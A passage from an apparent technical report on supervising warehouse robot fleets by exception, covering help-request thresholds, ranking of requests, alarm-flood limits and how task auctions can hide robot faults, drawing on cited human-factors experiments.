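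The break-even point falls to about seven and a half minutes if the supervisor can dismiss a false alarm in 30 seconds. But if robots stand still until someone answers, the fleet loses about 22 robot-hours a shift at the sensitive setting, compared with fewer than three at the stricter one. Frequent false alarms may also make people slower to answer real ones.

Amazon researchers have published a target for one such task, detecting when a robot arm has damaged packaging or picked up several items at once. Mitash, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *ARMBench* that missing a defect is worse than raising a false alarm, and that warehouses typically need to catch over 95 per cent of defects while wrongly flagging under 1 per cent of normal picks. Even a detector exactly at those limits would give the example warehouse 155 alerts a shift, and only half would be real defects. The paper's baseline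 models were much worse. The one that used still images caught 57 per cent of defects and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal picks.

Failed picks vary widely in their consequences, and a single average hides these differences. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) points out that if an item stays undamaged in its container, the robot only needs to try again. An item on the floor may get in the way of other robots or need a person to remove it, and picking up several items at once causes errors in later steps.

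A threshold for asking for help that is based only on the robot's time can create work for people, as the shelving arm in *Stow* shows. In 4.8 per cent of attempts, the arm failed to fully clear the elastic bands that hold items in place. It continued anyway, because trying took only one to four seconds and 60 per cent of these attempts succeeded. But these attempts caused 19 per cent of all drops, and a person had to deal with each dropped item. *Stow* concludes that this behaviour has to change as the system grows.

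A robot that can estimate the probability of a problem can apply a separate threshold to each type. It should ask when:

probability of a problem > cost of an alert / cost of a miss

If each alert takes 90 seconds and failing to ask for needed help loses five minutes, a robot should ask when the probability that it needs help reaches 30 per cent. If failing to ask loses half an hour, the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

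### A separate threshold for safety

If a miss could injure someone, the same formula gives a threshold close to zero. If a site judged such a miss to be 10,000 times as bad as an alert, the robot would have to act on a probability of one in 10,000, and engineers would need tens of thousands of recorded cases to check whether the model's estimates were accurate at that level. A cautious fixed rule is easier to defend. Under such a rule, if a sensor detects anything that could be a person in a closed aisle, the robot makes a safe stop and then raises the exception.

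The two thresholds also need separate controls. On a busy afternoon, a shift manager may reasonably make robots ask less often about doubtful bins. If the same control also sets the threshold for detecting people, the robots will become less cautious around technicians too. When safety stops are too frequent, engineers should look for the cause, such as a reflective jacket on a hook, before anyone considers loosening the threshold.

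### Asking when someone can answer

A robot's request for help is useful only if someone is free to respond. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated deliveries using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital. Staff had to load and unload the robots and sometimes clean them, so every delivery was also a request for help. Even under a dispatch rule that forecast the staff's workload, 46 per cent of robot deliveries began when no porter was idle.

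Siwek and Świetlicka then let a robot start only when staff were free to serve it. This halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness, mostly because fewer robots went out. The calls were for routine handovers, not faults, but a warehouse could use the same idea and, when the supervisor has a queue, hold back non-urgent jobs that often need help.

Raeissi (2018), in *Modeling Supervisory Control in Multi-Robot Applications*, let simulated robot boats decide whether to join the operator's queue or carry on at their own risk. The decision depended on how serious the problem was and how many requests were already waiting. This reduced idle time and improved the team's overall results compared with ordinary queues. However, a robot that carries on and fails leaves its tasks to the others, and Raeissi holds that a robot with a severe problem must not stay out of the queue just because the queue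 is long. A warehouse that lets robots make this choice should log every time one decides not to ask for help, or its records will show few requests even when the supervisor was overloaded.

Jiang and colleagues trained software on 134 simulated missions to make a similar judgement. The software predicted whether the robot would make progress alone and whether a person's help would be useful. The robot asked for help most often when progress alone seemed unlikely and help seemed likely to be useful.

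### Errors the robot does not recognise

A confidence threshold cannot catch an error that the robot makes with high confidence. Nieves gives the example of a box that bursts open and spills its contents. The robot might put each item on the conveyor, and every pick would count as a success, but the sorting machine further along handles parcels, not loose items. Plus One keeps some interventions out of its training data so that the model does not learn from such cases.

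In the 100,000 attempts that *Stow* analyses, the arm failed 14,141 times. In 9,311 of these failures, it kept hold of the item and could try again later. The other 4,830 were defects that someone had to fix, mostly items that fell to the floor. Many drops had the same causes as the harmless failures, but the arm did not sense the problem in time. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent and slid out, and the bag was too soft for the arm to detect.

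An independent check can catch some of these errors. Plus One uses another camera to check each parcel after the robot puts it down. In one version, if the camera detects two parcels instead of one, the conveyor runs backwards and drops them into a reject bin for an employee to sort out. In the example warehouse, a barcode scan at the packing station would catch the error if a robot had delivered the wrong bin with high confidence.

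### Finding faults from a robot's surroundings

Changes in a robot's surroundings can also reveal a fault. In *A Data-Driven Method for Metric Extraction to Detect Faults in Robot Swarms*, Lee, Milner and Hauert looked for measurements that separate faulty robots from normal ones in a warehouse swarm. Each robot takes the measurements itself, so the method does not monitor the whole swarm, but several of the measurements depend on what is near the robot. *Towards Fault Mitigation in a Robot Swarm Using Neuroevolution* (Lee and Hauert, 2023) gives the results on a scale where 1 is the clearest separation.

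| Fault | Most revealing measurement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot move | Speed | 1.00 |
| Side cameras fail | Number of objects in range | 0.91 |
| Cannot lift boxes | Number of deliveries | 0.72 |
| Cannot put boxes down | Number of deliveries | 0.63 |
| Moves at a tenth of full speed | Number of deliveries, or distance to the nearest object | 0.61 |
| Moves at half speed | How often the nearest wall changes | 0.19 |

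Speed alone is enough to identify a robot that cannot move, but it is almost useless for identifying one that cannot lift, which drives normally but delivers nothing. No measurement distinguishes half-speed robots well. This mattered little in early simulations with ten robots, because every remedy Lee and Hauert tried on half-speed robots, including removing them, made the swarm perform worse than doing nothing.

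Other swarms tolerate failures less well. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2018) cites earlier work in which partly failed robots that kept taking part were a particular problem for the swarm. In a narrow warehouse aisle, one robot moving at half speed could hold up every robot behind it.

### Harmful patterns among healthy robots

Robots can block one another even when none has a fault. Suppose four robots meet at a crossing, and each gives way to the one on its right. Each creeps forward, stops and tries again, and every small movement resets its timeout. None gets through, but all four are following their rules, so none raises an exception. The urgent order that robots keep passing to one another is a similar case.

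Only measurements of the group can reveal these patterns. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (Harwell and Gini, 2020) uses queueing theory and other methods to measure how well a swarm copes with growth, changing conditions and robot failures. In its warehouse scenario, control methods that regulated traffic and reduced congestion were the most suitable. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) measures a simulated storage swarm by how many requested items it delivers correctly in 500 seconds. Both works help engineers test and compare designs, so a site would still have to turn these measures into alarms.

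For example, the monitoring software could raise an exception when an order passes from one robot to another more than three times, or when robots are waiting at a crossing and none has passed for 30 seconds. In a decentralised fleet, missing reports would weaken such alarms. KAUST's *one bad apple can spoil a robot swarm* describes a way to monitor a swarm without relying on data from individual robots. The method detected several types of fault better than existing methods, but the researchers had not yet tried it on data from real robots.

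### The dispute over supervising by exception

All these triggers depend on a person being able to leave the fleet alone until called and then step in usefully. Dekker and Woods (1999) challenged that assumption in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They studied proposals to let aircraft choose their own routes while air traffic controllers handled only the exceptions.

They argue that such a controller has two bad choices. Intervening early means restricting many aircraft on thin evidence, because it is still unclear which ones a problem will affect. Waiting brings better evidence, but the controller then has to take over a worsening situation with little time left. An alarm threshold does not solve this, because it only automates the choice of when to intervene, and the moment it sets is typically too early or too late.

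In their study, four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through an invented incident. An aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb, with rush-hour traffic approaching. One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected, and one predicted "a mad scramble". A controller rejected the idea of having every pilot announce each move in advance because it would distract from the emergency. The group also considered controlling only the leading aircraft, but was unsure what those behind would do. They never agreed, and one finally asked whether they had to do anything.

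This evidence is weak because it comes from six people discussing, with no time limit, still images of a system that did not yet exist. Warehouse robots also differ from aircraft because they can stop and wait, but the rest of the fleet keeps working when one stops. If a supervisor takes four minutes to answer a stopped robot's request, other robots take over orders and crowd into neighbouring aisles in the meantime, so the request may no longer match the situation.

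This objection does not apply to every exception. Plus One's crew chiefs answer in about six seconds from one image, because choosing a parcel requires almost no knowledge of what happened before. The objection is stronger when a problem develops over time and involves several robots, as at aisle 12.

Defenders of exception reporting reply that constant monitoring also fails. Jiang and colleagues had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a four-legged robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected.

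| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (higher is worse) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

In the trial by Jiang and colleagues, people who had to rely on watching alone reported the highest workload and explored the least, even with a single robot. This is consistent with Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment, in which unnoticed problems caused the longest waits. But people who received alerts in the Jiang trial could still watch the robot on a map, so the results support adding alerts to watching but do not show that people can do without watching.

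*HELP* (2026), a method for training robots, combines the two. One person watches the robots from the floor, and either that person or a predictive model can request a takeover. A second person then controls the robot remotely. A warehouse that copied this would have to pay for both jobs.

Dekker and Woods propose another remedy, in which the machine reports growing difficulty before it reaches its limit. In a warehouse, a robot could report its second failed attempt at a pick-up or an unusually long detour. Sixty robots reporting separately would create the flood of messages that the controller objected to, so the screen would have to combine the reports, for example by shading each aisle by how many robots had recently turned back. Dekker and Woods did not test this design. At aisle 12, two or three robots would have turned back in the first few minutes, and the supervisor could have seen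 the aisle darken before any order was late.

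## Presenting and ranking requests for help

When the supervisor in the example warehouse finishes helping one robot, there is a 75% chance that at least one other is already waiting. The supervisor can pick the next robot from a list, or software can pick it and show only that request. Queueing theory favours letting software pick, but experiments with people support this much less strongly.

### Three ways to show a queue

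A screen can show every open request and let the supervisor choose. It can also show one request at a time, either in order of arrival or starting with the quickest to fix (shortest job first).

Suppose three robots stop in quick succession. Robot 8 needs ten minutes of remote driving, robot 23 needs 90 seconds of help and robot 51 needs 30 seconds, so the supervisor has 12 minutes of work in any order. If the supervisor helps them in order of arrival, they start moving again after 10, 11.5 and 12 minutes, an average of just over 11 minutes. If the supervisor works from the shortest job to the longest, they start moving again after 30 seconds, 2 minutes and 12 minutes, an average of just under five minutes.

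No other order gives a lower average delay. If a longer job comes directly before a shorter one, swapping them makes the shorter job end earlier by the length of the longer one, while the longer job ends later only by the length of the shorter one. Every other robot waits as long as before, so the total delay falls. Repeating the swap until no such pair is left puts the jobs in order from shortest to longest.

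Shortest job first helps most when handling times vary widely. In the earlier example, where one job in ten is long, it would cut the average wait from more than 11 minutes to just under five, but the long jobs would then wait about 14 and a half minutes.

That is a poor result if one of the long jobs is a robot blocking an aisle. When delay costs more for some robots than for others, the same swapping argument leads to a different score, and the supervisor should take the highest first:

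score = cost of each minute's delay / minutes of help needed

A robot that needs three minutes of help and has five others stuck behind it keeps six robots idle, so it scores 6 / 3 = 2. A robot that needs 1.5 minutes of help and blocks no others scores 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, and can wait.

Both rules assume that a worker, whether machine or person, performs just as well when someone else sets the order of the jobs. That may be true of a machine, but a person has to work out each robot's situation from scratch.

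### Experiments with forced queues

Lewis, Chien and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested that assumption in two experiments, described in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Volunteers searched a simulated office building for victims, using robots that followed set paths on their own. When a robot occasionally failed, the volunteer had to drive it by hand to its next waypoint. Finding victims was the main task and fixing robots came second.

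In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, so people had to spot failed robots on the map or in the video. Another had a panel showing the status of every robot. In the third, the panel showed only the oldest alarm, and the next one appeared after the person had fixed that robot or written it off. Every failure was equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered and the two alarm displays should have worked equally well.

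The area searched, the number of victims found and the overall workload did not differ significantly, but people noticed faults sooner when they could see all the alarms. Their delays in noticing faults totalled 933 seconds a session, compared with 1,210 without alarms. With the forced queue, the total was 1,120 seconds, which was not clearly better than having no alarms. People who saw all the alarms were also quicker to select a robot once a victim appeared on its camera, even though the alarms were unrelated to victims.

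In the second experiment, 30 people worked with eight robots and four kinds of failure: a stuck robot, a delay in obeying commands, a frozen camera and a position lost from the map. Ten other people had tried the repairs beforehand, so the researchers knew the typical repair time for each kind of failure. Every session now had alarms, and one of the displays used shortest job first.

| Average per session | All alarms shown | One at a time, shortest first | One at a time, order of arrival |
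|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims seen on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False or repeated marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Distance travelled (metres) | 321 | 310 | 293 |
| Total time from selecting a robot to marking a victim (seconds) | 389 | 478 | 583 |
| Frustration | Highest | Lower | Lower |

Again, the number of victims found did not differ significantly, and neither did the distance travelled. People who saw all the alarms missed the most victims and felt the most frustrated. Lewis and colleagues suggest that monitoring the panel and choosing robots left these people less attention for the search.

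The extra misses are less damaging than they look, because people found about as many victims with every display. Four more misses must therefore mean that about four more victims came into view. Robots that return to their paths sooner pass more victims, so a person who marks the same number misses more.

### What the experiments leave unexplained

An algorithm that chooses the next robot can help only if people work as well on its choice as on their own. Lewis and colleagues call this the attention scheduling hypothesis, and the results of both their experiments counted against it. In the first, people using the forced queue should have done as well as those using the full panel, but they took longer to select robots that had a victim in view. In the second, shortest job first should have given the best results, but people fixed no more failures with it than when they chose for themselves.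 They did make fewer false marks with it than with order of arrival, and fixed slightly more failures. A screen that must show requests one at a time should therefore not simply show the oldest first.

One possible reason is that software sends people back and forth across the building, so they have to find their bearings each time. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the distance between each robot a person selected and the one before. If the explanation were right, forced queues would have produced longer jumps than free choice. In the first experiment, the average distance was 22.7 with the forced queue and 23.1 with all alarms. In the second, the distance did not differ significantly between the three displays. The researchers concluded that the cause "remains unsolved".

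People may work less well when they have no say in switching robots, or the queue may have conflicted with what they were about to do. The forced queues also both selected the next robot and hid all the other requests, so these results don't show whether a visible list with a recommended order would have had the same drawback.

A follow-up study, *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), compared shortest job first with a full list when the automation was either 90 or 50 per cent reliable. The two displays performed equally well, a better result for shortest job first than in the earlier study. Higher reliability helped people fix more failures and respond to new events in good time, but the more frequent alerts also raised their workload. Chien and colleagues took the equal performance as confirmation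 that software can direct attention effectively, although queueing theory predicts that shortest job first should do better than a full list.

For the example warehouse, this favours a full list with a suggested next request at the top. On a normal day about two requests are waiting, so the supervisor can quickly read them all and the ranking makes little difference. The ranking matters more in a surge, when the supervisor has no time to read 40 entries.

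### What alerts do to the rest of the screen

A warehouse supervisor has to look for trouble that no robot reports, such as the blocked aisle 12, and a good list of requests can make that harder. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 21 people, mostly students, watched three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds a robot began to stray from its path, and six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the person steered it back first. In half the sessions, a list beside the map showed a warning as soon as a robot strayed.

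With six robots, people steered strays back about two seconds sooner when they had warnings, and the median number of robots that stopped completely fell from two to none. But more than half of the participants said that with warnings they used the map mainly to steer robots back and no longer to watch them. One reported losing sight of the other robots while attending to a warning. These accounts come from interviews after two-and-a-half-minute sessions, and the study did not track gaze. Even so, a warehouse supervisor who watches only the list of requests also risks losing sight of the other robots.

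Five participants wanted the warnings on the map, and Bahodi and colleagues also advise against separating alerts from the rest of the information. A warehouse screen could mark each request at the robot's position as well as in the list, so the supervisor sees the surrounding aisles when answering it.

Requests also interrupt whatever the supervisor is doing. *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 39 people watched recorded video from four or nine robots and reported any that stopped, circled or turned from side to side. After 15 to 40 seconds, a notification called them away, in one session to answer questions about a faulty robot and in another to type a message to a colleague. A third session had no interruptions.

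People watching nine robots reported a smaller share of faults than people watching four, and took longer to report them. Interruptions did not significantly affect either measure, but they raised workload, and the messages raised it more than the questions about robots. Participants also found it harder to return to the video after typing a message.

Interruptions may still do harm that Dahiya and colleagues did not measure. If a robot failed while someone was typing, they started timing only when that person returned to the video, whereas in a warehouse the robot would have been standing still since it failed. The task also required little memory, since people could see at a glance whether a robot was circling. A supervisor interrupted halfway through closing an aisle has more to remember, so the software should hold back messages about deliveries or lunch breaks until the command is complete.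 The researchers also suggest giving monitoring and fault correction to different people, which a site with two supervisors could try.

### Advice that looks ahead

Software can recommend a next step without hiding the alternatives. *Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration for Efficient Warehouse Operation* (Rosenfeld, Maksimov and colleagues) tested this in a simulated warehouse where ten robots brought shelves to packing stations. One worker unloaded the goods, packed the orders, dealt with fallen products and helped robots that malfunctioned. A log of open alarms stayed on the screen in order of arrival, and the worker could ignore the software's advice.

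For each action the worker could take, the software estimated how long an average person would need and predicted how many orders would follow. For example, removing a fallen product keeps robots out of the area while the worker is there, but marking the spot as closed sends them on longer routes. The better choice depends on how many orders have to pass that way. One version of the software looked one action ahead and another looked two ahead. A version that looked three ahead was too slow to run in real time.

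In 12.5-minute sessions with 26 orders, people packed an average of 22 orders without advice and 24 with one-step advice. In a second comparison, people packed 23.8 orders with one-step advice and 25 with two-step advice. But they followed only 81 per cent of the two-step advice, compared with 92 per cent of the one-step advice. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that people sometimes could not see the reason for the two-step advice. A short explanation beside each suggestion, such as "frees five robots", might help, though they did not test one.

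This is the most direct evidence for ranking in a warehouse, and it suggests the opposite of the forced-queue results, but it is limited. The first comparison had 15 people in each group, and with only 26 orders available, the best scores were close to the maximum. Much of the advice concerned unloading and packing, which a supervisor at a desk does not do.

Planning further ahead quickly requires too much computation. If each of ten robots can be in any of 15 states, the fleet has about 577 billion possible states, and an exact plan must specify which robot to help in each one. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) avoid this by treating the choice as a "restless bandit" problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing which slot machine, or one-armed bandit, to play. The machines are "restless" if they keep changing while the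 gambler plays another, as robots do while the supervisor is busy elsewhere.

The method looks at one robot at a time and imagines that help has a price. If help is free, it is worth giving to almost any robot that would benefit. As the price rises, there comes a point where helping this robot and leaving it alone are equally good. That price is the robot's score, known as its Whittle index:

expected cost if helped now + price of help = expected cost if left alone now

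The supervisor helps the robot with the highest score, and two supervisors take the top two. As a rough example, suppose 90 seconds of help would save 12 minutes of work for robot 8 or three minutes for robot 23. Each minute of help then saves up to eight minutes of work for robot 8 but only two for robot 23, so robot 8 comes first. The full calculation also allows for help that a robot may need later. It can rank a moving robot above a stopped one if the moving robot is about to enter a place where it is likely to fail.

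The method works only if a higher penalty for receiving help never makes help more attractive. Dahiya and colleagues show how to check this condition for each robot separately. When the condition holds, computing time grows in proportion to the number of robots, and a new robot can join without anyone recalculating the others' scores.

In simulations of delivery robots in a city, the index kept costs within about 13 per cent of the optimum for up to four robots and two operators, the largest teams for which the researchers could compute the optimum. With up to 25 robots, it did better than rules that looked one or two steps ahead. Helping stopped robots at random gave the worst results.

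The simulated operators always followed the index and lost nothing by switching. The Pittsburgh experiments call both assumptions into question. The mathematics also assumes that one robot's condition has no effect on another's, which is false in a narrow aisle.

### One failure and nine requests

Suppose robot 9 jams at the entrance to an aisle and eight others stop behind it. All nine time out and raise exceptions. Opening these separately, at 90 seconds each, would take the supervisor 13.5 minutes. Ranking them by shortest job first could make this worse, since the eight waiting robots may look like quick jobs and robot 9 like a long one. The supervisor would then handle all eight before reaching the jam that stopped them.

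Kaminka and Elmaliach, in *Single Operator, Multiple Robots*, point out that when robots depend on one another, a single failure produces such bursts of requests, but the robots left idle can help find the fault. They had 25 novices look for a disabled robot that had been walking in formation with two others. In one arrangement, the person drove the two working robots by hand, one at a time. In another, the two robots searched without the person's help, starting from where the formation suggested their partner should be. In a third, the person drove one robot while the other kept searching.

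The person and the robots got the best results overall when they searched together. When the missing robot was where its partners expected it, they found it about as quickly without the person. When it was far out of place, the combined search was significantly faster than either the person or the robots alone, and search times varied less between people. The experiment covered only the search for one robot, so it did not test how people handle the burst of requests. A warehouse could still use the idea by having a neighbouring robot send the supervisor a picture of one that has stopped communicating.

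To group requests by cause, the software needs to know what each robot is waiting for. Robots that negotiate with one another already have this information and could include it in their requests. For example, robot 30 could report that it is waiting for robot 12, and robot 12 that it is waiting for robot 9. The software can then follow the chain to a robot that is not waiting for another and show one entry, "robot 9 jammed, eight robots held up". If the chain leads back to its start, as with the four robots that give way to one another at a crossing, no robot is at fault and the supervisor has to order one of them back.

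When robots cannot identify the cause of a problem, software can look for something their requests have in common, such as an aisle, a lift or a recent software update. The screen should label these groupings as guesses.

Process plants have grouped related alarms for decades. At the Sizewell nuclear power station in England, one alarm sounds for a whole group when any alarm in it becomes active, and the individual alarms are displayed only as information, according to Honeywell's *Synopsis*. The reactor protection equipment has four redundant sets, and applying the principle "one cause, one alarm" to it made it possible to cut the number of alarms from 696 to 233.

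Grouping can hide a second fault among the warnings from the first. Digital Refining's *Alarm floods and plant incidents* describes how alarms from a new problem join an existing flood with nothing to tell the two causes apart. If one of the eight robots behind robot 9 also has an overheating battery, that warning must stay outside the group. Norwegian guidance for the petroleum industry, *YA 711 Principles for alarm systems design*, addresses this with "key alarms", which remain visible and usable during an overload and must include all important safety alarms.

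The software should also keep the eight requests open until the robots move. If robot 12 is still stopped a minute after robot 9 is freed, it has its own problem and needs a separate entry.

### Alarm limits from the process industries

The best-known limits on how many alarms one person should receive in a refinery or power station come from Publication 191 of EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, and from the American standard ISA-18.2. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises both. Each operator should receive an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, and an average of more than two is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and operators should face floods less than 1 per cent of the time. The summary draws on EEMUA's third edition, so anyone writing these limits into a contract should check them against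 the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

Real plants have far exceeded such limits. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an incident in which Esso's investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

The example warehouse has 30 exceptions an hour, or five every ten minutes. That is five times the target and two and a half times the 12 an hour that Chemical Engineering gives as the most an operator can manage over the long term. Even if exceptions arrived independently, a ten-minute period would contain more than ten of them about twice every three shifts. Taken literally, the limits would allow one supervisor 12 to 24 robots, compared with 56 in the earlier calculation from utilisation.

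The two results differ because a refinery alarm takes longer to deal with than a robot exception. The IChemE Safety Centre explains the target by assuming that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. Six such alarms take an hour, while 30 exceptions of 90 seconds each take 45 minutes. The guide warns that other industries must recalibrate its figures, and Chemical Engineering says that more research into human performance is still needed to validate the targets.

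A warehouse should therefore apply the limits to exceptions that need diagnosis, such as an aisle from which nothing has come for ten minutes, and count quick confirmations separately. If five of the 30 exceptions an hour need diagnosis, the supervisor is within the target for those five, as long as the other 25 really are quick.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators need enough time to carry out their response before the situation gets worse. This test suits a warehouse better than a count does. The example warehouse fails it whenever a request to close an aisle is among the one in seven requests that wait more than ten minutes.

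Giving priority to a small share of requests can solve this without another supervisor. The standards suggest giving about 5 per cent of alarms high priority, 15 per cent medium and 80 per cent low. Under the same queue assumptions as before, if the supervisor always takes the top 5 per cent of requests next, the average wait for those requests falls from 4.5 minutes to about 70 seconds, while the others wait only about ten seconds longer. If half of all requests had top priority, they would wait nearly two minutes on average, and the rest more than seven.

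## Setting limits on automatic reassignment and re-planning

Robots deal with many problems by passing work to one another, so those problems never reach the supervisor's list of requests. This keeps orders moving, but it can remove the only visible sign that something is wrong. A site has to decide which changes the robots may make on their own and what record they must leave.

### How robots agree on who takes a task

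*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) sets out the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a widely used method for sharing tasks without an auctioneer. Each robot has a "bundle" of tasks it plans to do, and the robots compare bids with their neighbours until they reach "consensus" on the winners.

Suppose robots A, B and C could each fetch the same bin. The job would add 40 seconds to A's existing work, 30 to B's and 55 to C's. The highest bid wins in this algorithm, so the software must turn shorter times into higher bids. If each bid is 100 minus the number of added seconds, A bids 60, B bids 70 and C bids 45.

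Guillet, Grand and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*, describe what each robot does:

1. It calculates how much each open task would add to the score of its own plan, trying the task at every point in its route. It adds the best task for which it can beat the highest bid it knows of, and repeats this until its list is full or it can win nothing more.
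2. It sends its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for each task, the name of the robot that made it, and the time of its last contact with each robot.
3. It compares their lists with its own. If another robot has bid more for one of its tasks, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards.
4. It fills the gaps with new bids, and the exchange continues until no list changes.

In the example, suppose A and B are out of each other's radio range but C can reach both. The table shows the winning robot on each list.

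| | A's list | C's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | A, with 60 | C, with 45 | B, with 70 |
| After one exchange | A, with 60 | B, with 70 | B, with 70 |
| After two exchanges | B, with 70 | B, with 70 | B, with 70 |

After the first exchange, A and B both still list the task as their own. The second exchange resolves the conflict because C passes B's bid on to A. The algorithm guarantees a conflict-free result only if messages can travel between any two robots, directly or through others. If a radio dead spot cuts A off, A and B may both set out for the bin.

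Because of the rule in step 3 about later tasks, a single new bid can reassign several orders. Suppose A had also won a second bin on the next rack, with a bid that assumed it would already be there for the first. When A loses the first bin, it must also release the second, and the robots bid for that one again.

### How a repair can hide a fault

B wins the auction and fetches the bin in 30 seconds. Weeks later, a worn wheel doubles B's time to 60 seconds, which lowers its score to 40. A now wins with a score of 60 and fetches the bin in 40 seconds, ten seconds longer than B used to take. The auction has worked as intended, but no timeout expires and no robot raises an exception, so nobody learns about the wheel.

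Fleet totals will hardly show the loss. Each robot in the example warehouse completes about 133 tasks a shift. If B completes only 80, the other 59 robots can make up the difference by averaging less than one extra task each. B's average time per task may look normal too, because B now wins only the tasks closest to it.

The software can measure B's decline by dividing B's time for a trip by the time a healthy robot would need for the same trip from the same place. Here the ratio is 60 / 30, or 2. The software should calculate it for trips that B lost in the auction as well as for those it completed. In the basic algorithm, robots pass on only the highest bid for each task, and B sends no bid if it has already received A's bid of 60. B must therefore log the times it calculates even when it does not bid.

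All this assumes that B's software has detected the slowdown. If the software still plans as though the wheel were sound, B bids 70, wins and takes 60 seconds. The bin is then 30 seconds late instead of 10, but the completed trip reveals the problem directly.

Traffic slows healthy robots too, so the expected trip time should come from other robots that recently drove the same stretch. If trip times typically vary by 25 per cent around the expected time, a trip that takes twice as long stands out at once. A slowdown of 10 per cent would take about 56 trips to stand out clearly, which is less than half a shift's work. Half-speed robots were hard to identify in Lee and Hauert's simulations, so a site should test the ratio of actual to expected time on robots it has deliberately slowed.

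In simulations, HECTOR, the hybrid system built by Wang and colleagues, kept working despite much worse faults. Its success rate was 100 per cent with fleets of 120, 150 and 170 robots, at failure probabilities of both 5 and 10 per cent. At the higher failure rate, the response time rose from 923 to 1,120 seconds with 170 robots but fell from 378 to 347 seconds with 120. An operator who watched only success rate and response time could not have told how many robots had failed.

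The fleet also needs a history of which robots have held each task. The robots' working lists contain only the latest winner for each task, so each reassignment should add an entry to a permanent log.

| Entry | Example | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, order, old robot and new robot | 10:14:05, order 4418, from B to A | Who held the order at any moment |
| Both robots' estimates | B 60 seconds, A 40 seconds | Whether the change saved time |
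| Expected time for a healthy robot in B's place | 30 seconds | Whether B is getting worse |
| Reason for the change | B slower than expected | Which causes keep coming back |
| Earlier changes to this order | None | Whether the order keeps moving without progress |

Both robots should write the entry, so that a copy survives if either robot fails. A weekly count of the orders each robot gave up because of its own condition would then rank B near the top, even though B never requested help.

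### Experiments with people who reviewed plans

A site could instead ask the supervisor to review each new plan. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how often to ask for this review, using a simulation that ran the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Each participant supervised two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones once the participant approved.

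Participants decided which tasks went into the plan, and the vehicles divided those tasks among themselves. The vehicles could later swap tasks without the participants' approval. A review screen compared the current plan with the proposed one, and participants could accept the proposed plan, reject it or try adding a task to see whether the software could fit it in. The simulation did not include vehicle faults, so it could not test whether reviewers would notice a problem like the one with B's wheel.

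Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid re-planning could cause high workload and make the whole system perform worse. Thirty-one people took part in three ten-minute sessions, with a prompt to review a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could also open the review screen at any other time. People who ignored the prompts and re-planned rapidly on their own increased their workload and limited the vehicles' performance.

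Only nine of the 31 operators consistently reviewed plans when prompted. In a second analysis in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues compared these nine with one operator who accepted every plan. That operator completed 27 sessions, nine at each interval, and usually responded within half a second.

The nine operators changed about 30 per cent of the proposed plans. At every prompt interval they found over 20 per cent more targets than the operator who accepted every plan, and at best 50 per cent more. They also searched up to 30 per cent more of the area when prompted every 30 or 45 seconds, but the difference was not significant at 120 seconds. They were busy 44 per cent of the time on average, with no significant difference between intervals.

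Human input did not measurably improve tracking, which the software already managed 79 to 99 per cent of the time, or increase the number of hostile targets destroyed. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people are good at judging where to search and when to look again, while tracking depends on fast, exact calculation. Similarly, a warehouse supervisor may know that a lorry is running late but will not calculate travel times better than the robots.

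The 50 per cent figure is a best case. The researchers selected the nine after the experiment, and the nine had performed significantly better than the other 22. They also had more video-gaming experience than average, so the gain may partly reflect who was selected. They were compared with a single person, who never added a search task. The nine could add search tasks, so the extra targets cannot be credited to plan review alone.

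Every plan in both groups also needed approval, so the experiment did not test vehicles that re-planned freely. Approval delayed new tasks until the next review. Cummings and colleagues think this is why the operator who accepted everything searched more area at longer review intervals, since vehicles searched when they had no other task, which happened more often while new tasks awaited approval. In the example warehouse, a review every 120 seconds would hold back about 33 new tasks at a time, for a minute each on average.

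### Letting operators choose how often to review

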